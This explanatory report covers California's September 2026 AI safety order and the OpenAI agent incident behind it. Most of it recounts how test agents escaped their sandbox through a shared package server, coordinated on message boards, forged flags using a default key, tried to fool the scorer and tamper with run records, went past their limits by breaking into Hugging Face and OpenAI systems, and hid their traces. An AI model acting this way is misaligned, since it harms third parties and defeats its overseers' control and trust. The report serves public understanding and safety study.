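# The AI incidents behind Newsom's September 2026 AI safety order

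## What did Newsom order in September 2026?

On 18 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which covers the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. He set deadlines for state agencies to put two new state laws on outside AI audits into effect. He also gave the agencies two months to advise him on stricter law, including a requirement that AI companies build a "kill switch", an emergency means of shutting a model down. News coverage tied the order to several incidents involving AI agents from the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the agents broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations. In the best-known incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company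 that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Models, agents, sandboxes and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Under California law, a model qualifies if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. Computation is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

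An agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a whole task by itself, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The agent uses tools such as a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). The model proposes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model picks its next step. This loop can go on for hours without a person approving each step, and a developer can run many agents at once.

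Because an agent acts on real computers, developers usually confine it to a sandbox, a machine meant to be isolated from the outside world. That isolation depends on software and network settings, which can contain mistakes, and an agent that is good at finding mistakes in software may find them.

Developers use sandboxes mainly for safety evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The results help them decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. To measure hacking skill, for instance, testers might give an agent a program with a known flaw and score whether it breaks in. The test only works if the agent actually attempts an attack. The sandbox is the main thing keeping that attack from being a crime, so a containment failure matters more here than in a test of arithmetic.

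### The provisions

Newsom's order contains three numbered instructions, preceded by recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give a governor's reasons but impose no duties. In the recitals, he mentions people who had apparently tried to use AI products to make bioweapons, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". He names no company. He also cites calls from inside the industry for slower development and stricter regulation, and blames the president and congressional leaders for the lack of federal action.

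The first concerns Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which Newsom had signed earlier that month. The law provides for certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks. By 1 May 2027, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, must decide how these organizations apply and what criteria they have to meet, and publish the result.

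The second gives the same agency until 1 December 2027 to carry out its first duties under another new law, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), and begin the next ones. MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances \`Kill Switch'* (2026) explains that the law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprint of Kuang's article, points out that neither law requires an AI company to hire anybody.

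The third instruction is the one that made the news. By 16 November 2026 the agency had to send the governor recommendations, after consulting the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts. Newsom asked about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changing state law in at least four ways:

- Every large frontier developer would have to host a designated verification organisation on site in its labs, where the verifiers would carry out periodic audits and evaluations.
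- Developers would have to get independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that they already file.
- Developers would have to create a kill switch for frontier models, and a verification organisation would check on an ongoing basis that the switch works.
- The state would widen its definition of a "critical safety incident", the kind of event a developer must report, to take in a range of loss-of-control incidents. These are events in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to prevent it.

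Only the last item refers directly to the events of 2026. Newsom asked for a definition "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers", which suggests that his office doubted whether the existing one did. The order does not define the kill switch. Shutting down a frontier model might mean stopping a single agent, withdrawing the model from every customer or halting a training run, and each of those needs a different mechanism and a different person to operate it. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included outside audits and a kill switch.

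The first three proposals all depend on independent verification organisations, and the agency has until May 2027 just to decide how organisations apply for certification. A law passed quickly based on the November recommendations could therefore require companies to admit verifiers before the state had certified any. Lawmakers could avoid this with a later start date or a temporary arrangement, but even on the most favourable reading, companies would not have embedded auditors for some time.

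### Who has to do what

All three numbered instructions in the order are directed at the Government Operations Agency. The order doesn't bind AI companies, so it didn't require developers without a kill switch to add one.

The signed order "does not require a shutoff yet", as the summary of CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) correctly states. Other headlines could easily have given readers a different impression. Fox Business used the word "mandate" in Cirrone's *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (2026). That is defensible if it means that Newsom moved a mandate a step closer, but wrong as a description of what companies had to do the next morning. The governor's press office had encouraged that sort of reading by promising to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch" in the full title of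 its announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026). CNN was more careful, and Wright's *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (2026) treated the switch as a proposal.

Companies' existing duties came from statute. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for handling specified high-risk situations, according to a bill analysis by California Assembly staff. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The order did not change these duties. To add to them, Newsom needed, in the words of the third instruction, "amendments to existing state laws", which have to go through the Legislature.

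Even the state's duties under the order are only weakly binding. The order's closing paragraph disclaims any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against California or its agencies, so a resident or campaign group could not use it in court to hold the agency to a deadline. Both 2027 dates also fall after Newsom leaves office in January, and a new governor can revoke a predecessor's orders. The audit laws would remain in force because they are statutes, but the agency might not keep to the same pace in carrying them out.

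### The advisers

On 23 September Newsom named four outside experts to advise on the recommendations. Their posts and fields, as Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists them, are these:

- Jason Goldman comes from technology products and digital government. He led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years, later became the first person to serve as the White House's chief digital officer, and sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity.
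- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and on the design of legal, regulatory and technical systems for AI.
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, directs its Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab. She is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
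- Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford University, studies the governance of frontier science and technology, and was a senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute.

The group is mostly governance specialists. The announcement describes none of them as an expert in computer security, although the order asked about technical feasibility and the incidents were break-ins. Newsom's office said the group would consult technical researchers working on AI safety. Goldman called "whether a model can be reliably shut down" one of the hardest questions in the field, which is more cautious than the press office's talk of advancing a switch.

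### What became of the recommendations

Newsom published the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, with a summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The order's deadline of 16 November was for delivery to the governor's office, so publication two days later does not mean that the agency was late. The agency had consulted the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services, as Newsom had instructed. On his questions, the report favours compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

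The agency also went beyond the four questions, which the order's words "at least" allowed. It proposed that the state write baseline safety standards for all AI developers, whereas SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework. It also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the governor's office's term for AI models designing their replacements with no person involved.

Accounts of that last proposal differ. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praises the report and says it includes a ban on recursive self-improvement. But AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign that wants an immediate cap, quotes this sentence from the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign describes the proposal as a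 standby authority, for use once automated AI research creates a material risk of catastrophe. Its account is probably more reliable, because the sentence it quotes goes against what it wants, and "ban" overstates the proposal.

Newsroom America's round-up includes much praise for the report and no criticism. It drew on two releases from the governor's side, so it is better evidence of who supported the report than of how the public received it.

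Neither the order nor the report that followed it requires companies to do anything. The report's proposals need legislation, and Newsom had been considering calling lawmakers into a special session, outside their regular calendar, to take it up. He had raised the idea the day before he signed the order. After the report came out, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI, urged him either to call a special session or to act on the recommendations under his existing powers.

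Newsom did not call a special session in November. On 23 November he told the Sacramento Press Club, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner." Three days later, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (Focal News, 2026) reported that legislative leaders had still made no public commitment. On 1 December, Newsom still described a special session as the ideal route because laws passed in one could take effect immediately, Wolffe (2026) reported in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*. But with a new Legislature due to be sworn in on 7 December, Wolffe thought any call was more likely to come from Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

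Newsom announced that day that he instead planned to issue another executive order the following week, to let agencies start preparing for AI safety laws that he thinks could pass within months. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but he didn't name them. Wolffe points to two state senators with related proposals. Josh Becker has a bill on the pacing of AI development, and Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

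Becerra's position on AI safety has become firmer since the order. On the day Newsom signed it, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm AI safety policies. In November, as governor-elect, Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He takes office in January 2027.

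## What happened in the Hugging Face hack?

OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking skill. Hundreds of them took part, though nobody had told them to. They copied private source code and data and collected passwords for much of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents were its own.

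Most of the detail comes from two accounts published on 26 August. The first is a technical report by OpenAI, which covers April to July; *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) is a shorter version. The second is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which focuses on 7 to 13 July. For it, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed the agents' messages and transcripts on OpenAI's premises.

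Neither account is ideal evidence, because OpenAI was describing its own failure and the outside investigators relied on OpenAI for data and on AI models to sift it. The investigators warn that those models made mistakes, so their counts are best treated as estimates. But the two accounts agree on the main events. Times below are in UTC.

### The test and the models

To pass the ExploitGym test, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

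Two OpenAI models carried out the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it.

Wijk and colleagues report that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on "HPIM", a "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest on Sol. HPIM is almost certainly the model OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. OpenAI lists only Sol and Internal Model 1 in the intrusion, and its description of Internal Model 1 matches HPIM: a very persistent research model, not meant for release, that did most of the hacking.

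The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they did have access to Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted on its own network so that agents could install software packages. Artifactory could go online to fetch packages. Agents in many sandboxes used the same copy of it with the same login, even though OpenAI meant to keep those agents apart.

### May and June: the first message board

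On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required Google Drive files it could not open. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, leaving a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing protein database file deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

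On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to fetch outside web pages, which gave them internet access that OpenAI had not intended. The same day, other agents went online through a second OpenAI service, a web cache. These agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens (strings that work like passwords) exposed on the internet, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay program there. This happened more than six weeks before the July break-in, and OpenAI has found no evidence that the two were connected.

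In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training new models in the same environment. Training of a "highly persistent" model, presumably Internal Model 1, began on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a write-up by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) of a talk OpenAI gave in August. The model had access to Artifactory, including messages that agents running on earlier models had left, so it trained with a message board and a way onto the internet already in place.

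On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym obtained administrator rights over Artifactory and created their own administrator accounts. Within three days they were running their own programs on it.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

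This looks like the best chance OpenAI missed. The responders had identified the test, the channel and the method of getting around the network two weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI later said that on 5 July the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders in charge of the response. That may well be true, but other people in the company had described the board correctly eight days earlier.

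### The outage and the clean-up

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. An alert went off the next day, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs that could run commands. They could tell that someone or something had taken over the service.

They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. They also removed the shared login from new research jobs and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. A rebuilt copy came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. The rebuild incidentally wiped the message board.

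The repair seemed to work at first, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed on 6 July. But Artifactory could still go online, agents could still connect to it, and many of them still shared one copy. The responders had fixed a known software flaw but hadn't stopped agents from looking for such flaws and telling each other what they found.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The first agent runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at around 21:00 that evening. Despite the clean-up, an agent had reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project by 00:06 on 8 July, roughly three hours later.

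### A second board and a way out

Over the next few days, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. On 8 July, agents found that they could create folders in the rebuilt Artifactory and write messages in the folder names.

At around 23:00 one agent, named PHASEONE10841 after its assigned task, used this method to ask for help with a problem it had concluded was impossible. Other agents found the message and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

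The agents also started to divide the work. A second agent, with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a larger budget, took over its notes and began assigning jobs. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that took them on often passed parts to others. Most of this effort went into finding ways to cheat on the test.

On the morning of 9 July, agents got into an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The application ran CyberGym, another hacking test, and by the evening two agents had full control of the isolated environment it ran in. This gave the agents a computer outside OpenAI, which they later used as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

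That same day, agents found a leaked login for an account at a company OpenAI calls only "Organization 1" and used the account to store stolen credentials and attack files. The company may be Docker, since Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a later investigation by outside researchers, records uploads of software images to Docker Hub.

At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Wijk and colleagues mention only two, so some may not have been in use at first. The tokens belonged to Hugging Face users and let anyone who held them upload material to the site, but did not give access to the company's own servers. For the rest of the day, agents tried to create accounts and asked the owners of private datasets for access. A few of these requests succeeded.

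Nobody at OpenAI noticed any of this. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but they did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly. But OpenAI made this assessment after its researchers had tuned their monitoring methods to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident.

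### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets users upload datasets, and its servers process each one so that visitors can preview it. At 04:38 on 11 July, one of those servers opened a dataset that an agent had built as a trap and returned some of the company's internal settings, including credentials for its live systems. The credentials were on the agents' message board within half an hour.

Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during this period, and over 90% of them joined the attack. They estimated that about 700 agents took part in total. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack.

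Until 16:07, the agents could read certain information from the servers but could not control them. Then an agent that went by JAN183411 ran the first command on a Hugging Face server. By the end of the day, agents had full control of at least one production machine (one that serves real users). Around midnight, they obtained a list of about 54 destinations on the company's internal network. According to OpenAI, they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers) in under 13 hours.

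At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including JAN183411, which had become one of the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think some outside process ended the runs. OpenAI was still unaware of the attack, so this was probably not a response to it.

The remaining agents continued the intrusion without the coordinators. Later on 12 July, they collected database passwords, cloud credentials and dozens of keys to other companies' services from Hugging Face's servers. That evening, they joined Hugging Face's private network from the application on Modal, and in the first hour of 13 July they downloaded source code.

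Hugging Face locked the agents out later that day and got Modal to close off the customer's application. Some agents found that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and one reported this to the board. Others attributed the errors to routine maintenance and waited.

### What the agents took

OpenAI and Hugging Face have between them given a fairly full list of what the agents reached at Hugging Face:

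- They ran their own code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, and gained administrator-level access to at least one cluster.
- They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and internal messaging system. The Swarm traces researchers found that agents also searched the company's Slack, its staff chat, for information about the test.
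- They downloaded four private code repositories. In one private repository they made changes and opened a draft request to merge them, but the changes never reached a release.
- They copied private datasets, including a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account, which they brought back into OpenAI's own environment.

One agent encrypted a private CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI does not describe those rows as encrypted.

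As of 16 July, Hugging Face had found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications that its users rely on, and it had verified that its own published software was clean. This finding mattered most to outsiders, because a hidden change to a popular model could have spread to everyone who downloaded it. OpenAI later described agents using public datasets on the site to store stolen material and to pass commands to the servers they had taken over, but neither company has reported that agents altered a model that other people were using.

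The damage at Modal was limited to one customer, and Modal's own platform was not compromised. The company's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that the customer had left its application open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI's investigators also found no harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of one account. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that agents had used during the hack, and said the agents had only read two of them. It had also found a few more such accounts linked to other tests.

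### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

The agents had also been targeting OpenAI's systems. On 9 July, one of them began planting a fake software image in Artifactory under a trusted name to get OpenAI's test equipment to run it. OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it.

On the morning of 13 July, agents broke into the rebuilt Artifactory and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials. They left the key material, and code for using it, in a part of the storage that any agent could read. Six days later, agents in a separate test found the material and again gained administrator access. They ran on a third model, an unreleased relative of Astra, which was then OpenAI's next model. Removing Internal Model 1 after 13 July would not have been enough to prevent this, because the key material and code its agents had left were still on a shared server.

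At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials linked to Artifactory, but the agents got much further before anyone stopped them. At 14:43, they used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 entries in the system where OpenAI stored passwords and keys for its research infrastructure, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. At 15:59, they took full control of an underlying server, and that day they also became administrators of a whole research cluster. They set up public connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

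OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Three minutes earlier, an agent had solved one of the assigned hacking problems as the testers intended.

The next day, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. The agents reached research infrastructure and got far into it.

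### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face by then, but as a worried customer. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked whether any of its data there was affected.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored at Organization 1, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems, which was part of the same incident. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1.

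Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attackers. OpenAI's monitoring detected the attack on OpenAI on 19 July, but the responders saw no link to Hugging Face then. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, it is hard to say when OpenAI would have made the connection.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Details of the hack became public over more than two months, starting on 16 July with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company also said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the attack.

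Hugging Face also said that its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI, it turned out, had been running the attacking agents with such filters turned off.

The attacker was still anonymous on 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The next day, OpenAI identified itself as the source, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" had escaped from a "highly isolated environment" during a test and gone to Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions.

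OpenAI issued that statement a day after it made the connection, but later accounts changed parts of it. A week later, OpenAI explained that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. By late August, it had acknowledged that agents had been getting out of the environment since May. Wijk and colleagues also gave a different motive, concluding that the agents were mainly after information about how the test was scored. Nothing in the July statement indicated that, only days before the hack, OpenAI had dealt with an earlier takeover of Artifactory by its own agents.

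On 24 July, an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on OpenAI for "radical transparency". He asked it to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

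Hugging Face again published before OpenAI, releasing a long technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its investigators had recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and estimated that the attackers spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. OpenAI followed with a short update on 28 July, which Forlini (2026) contrasted with Hugging Face's 23-page report in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

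On 5 August, OpenAI staff gave a late-added talk at Black Hat, a security conference. They traced events back to 8 May, described the first message board, the June takeover of Artifactory and the outage, and disclosed how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems. The public had already known about a test that went wrong in July, but the talk showed that the trouble had begun two months earlier, during training.

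The reports of 26 August added an estimate of about 700 attacking agents and OpenAI's acknowledgement of the sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June. Neither event appears in Willison's timeline of the August talk. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signs should have led to an earlier response.

These were the fullest accounts available when Newsom signed his order on 18 September. The Swarm traces investigation, published a week later, used only evidence that the agents had left in public. It reported that agents had ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove traces of their work.

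## Why did the OpenAI agents attack, and is "rogue" the right word?

The agents attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on a test. Most of them had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. They had found a way to work out the correct answers anyway, but they expected the scorer to reject answers they hadn't reached in the intended way. They were looking for clues at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were reached, and the attack gained the agents no points.

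OpenAI and the outside investigators broadly agree on this. Commentators still disagree about whether the agents went "rogue" and whether the hack was mainly one company's security failure or an early sign of something worse.

### Impossible tasks

OpenAI told the agents to use only the flaw named in each ExploitGym task and warned that they would fail if they used another method, according to Wijk and colleagues.

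But some flaws are no use to an attacker. For instance, a bug may affect only data that the program never looks at again. This can be hard to tell in advance, and ExploitGym's developers accidentally included tasks with such flaws. They estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks are impossible for this reason. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's models also concluded that some tasks were impossible, which appears to have pushed them towards cheating.

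OpenAI reviewed its results and found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the hack, so the agents looking for help were overwhelmingly the ones that were stuck.

The 22% is lower than the developers' estimate, which may be too high. But OpenAI's scorer only checked for the right flag, so its models may also have "solved" some impossible tasks by a route the developers had ruled out.

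OpenAI also let some of the agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. An agent that got stuck would soon run out of a small reasoning budget, but with a large one it could spend days trying other things.

### The check that did not exist

Less than an hour after the main message board opened, an agent called c03220 suggested a way to get the flag for any task. ExploitGym generates its flags with a hash-based message authentication code, a formula that mixes data with a secret key so that nobody can predict the result without the key. But the developers had published their code with a default key, and c03220 guessed that OpenAI had never changed it. Another agent later extracted a real flag from its target program and found that it matched the calculated one. Wijk and colleagues say the agents had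 a universal cheat within four hours.

They could have submitted those flags and passed. They held back because some of them had read the ExploitGym paper, which requires an agent to find the correct flag by using the intended flaw. They inferred that an AI model would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to notice.

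OpenAI had not built that check into its version of the test. It calls the episode a "failed metagame", meaning the agents were trying to outwit a scoring system they had misunderstood. Their mistake was reasonable, though, because OpenAI had threatened in its instructions to fail them for using the wrong method.

If the agents had known how the scoring really worked, they might not have attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI's test would then have credited the models with hacking skill they had not shown.

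Instead, the agents spent days trying to get past the imaginary check. Some built easier versions of their target programs and tried to swap them in. Others set up scripts to report to the board when the scorer ran, so that later agents could learn how it worked. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs, mostly to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and succeeded in some small tests.

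This motive differs from the one OpenAI gave in July, when it said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* summarizes the new version, in which the agents had already succeeded in cheating and were trying to hide it.

The July version was incomplete but had some basis. Wijk and colleagues had AI models review the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The two aims also overlap, because a genuine solution would have passed the imaginary check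 too.

In a passage that ZeroPath quotes, Hugging Face describes the intrusion as "from the agent's point of view, an attempt to cheat the evaluation", a conclusion that holds under either version.

### From a dead end to Hugging Face

PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main message board, is the clearest example of how a stuck task led to a break-in. About seven hours after finding that it could create folders in Artifactory, it asked other agents for ideas. By then it had concluded that its assigned bug was useless, because the target program threw away the data the bug affected.

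The next morning PHASEONE10841 came across a Hugging Face dataset that recorded another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, which shares many of ExploitGym's tasks. It thought the records might help, but reading them required the owner's approval, so it asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, this request began the search that led to the attack.

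Another agent, called 38148c, then found working credentials, and later a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own files. After another agent reproduced the method, an agent called MARB051 stopped trying to get its own code into the scorer because it judged the new opening more important. It posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work, and hundreds of agents joined within hours.

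At first, PHASEONE10841 was only trying to read one restricted dataset. Each later step took the group further from the test, and at least one agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. Some thought the company might host part of the scorer, or the programs they were supposed to attack. PHASEONE10841's successor assigned agents to look for such a connection. They found none, and the successor seems to have lost interest. JAN183411, which became a leader of the attack, hoped to find logs from earlier agents that had tried its task. It reasoned that the logs might contain new ideas even if those agents had all failed, and that it had budget to spare for helping others.

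### What training had rewarded

OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also found evidence that its own training had encouraged at least some of these behaviours.

Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. About a decade ago, OpenAI described an agent that did this in a boat-racing game. It kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

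The problem is harder to contain in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. If a cheat earns a high score and nobody catches it, training makes cheating more likely. OpenAI gives two examples from its investigation:

- An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It was allowed to send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a flaw in this arrangement, used it to reach the hidden copy and pasted the original code into its answer.
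- An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a specified update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had more privileges than it should have, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

Both agents received a reward. The second case looks a lot like the July incident on a small scale, since the agent could not complete its task as intended and broke into the surrounding system to finish it.

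OpenAI then used AI monitors to look for similar behaviour across a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. Agents probed systems outside their task more often as the run went on. Unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which models use an official tool to divide up a job, and that agents without the tool learned to improvise one.

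Persistence is harder to call a fault, because OpenAI wanted it. A model that gives up easily is not much use on a long project. Ingenuity is also hard to call a fault, since users often want a model to find a shortcut. OpenAI concedes that the line between wanted and unwanted shortcuts is hard to draw in training. It now makes more use of scoring that rewards a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

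The evidence for the last of the four patterns comes from the hack itself. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

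OpenAI's account of the training is plausible, and more credible because it is against the company's interest. But it relies only on OpenAI's data, because the outside investigators did not examine training. A rising rate also doesn't prove that the rewards caused what happened in July, and OpenAI says only that they "may have contributed".

OpenAI may have had some warning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the Financial Times reported that after earlier tests showed that models could escape their environments, OpenAI had heard that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

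### What the agents knew

The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them understood they were doing something they weren't supposed to do. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended. They found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. The samples are too small to estimate what share of the 700 attackers realised this, but the investigators considered the evidence strong.

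The agents rarely stopped even when they knew the attack was out of scope. One agent reasoned that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. That figure covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. Those counted had already joined a group devoted largely to cheating, so the figure is weak evidence of how a typical agent would have reacted.

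A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and reasoned: "clearly unethical. We won't." Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete any of Hugging Face's machines.

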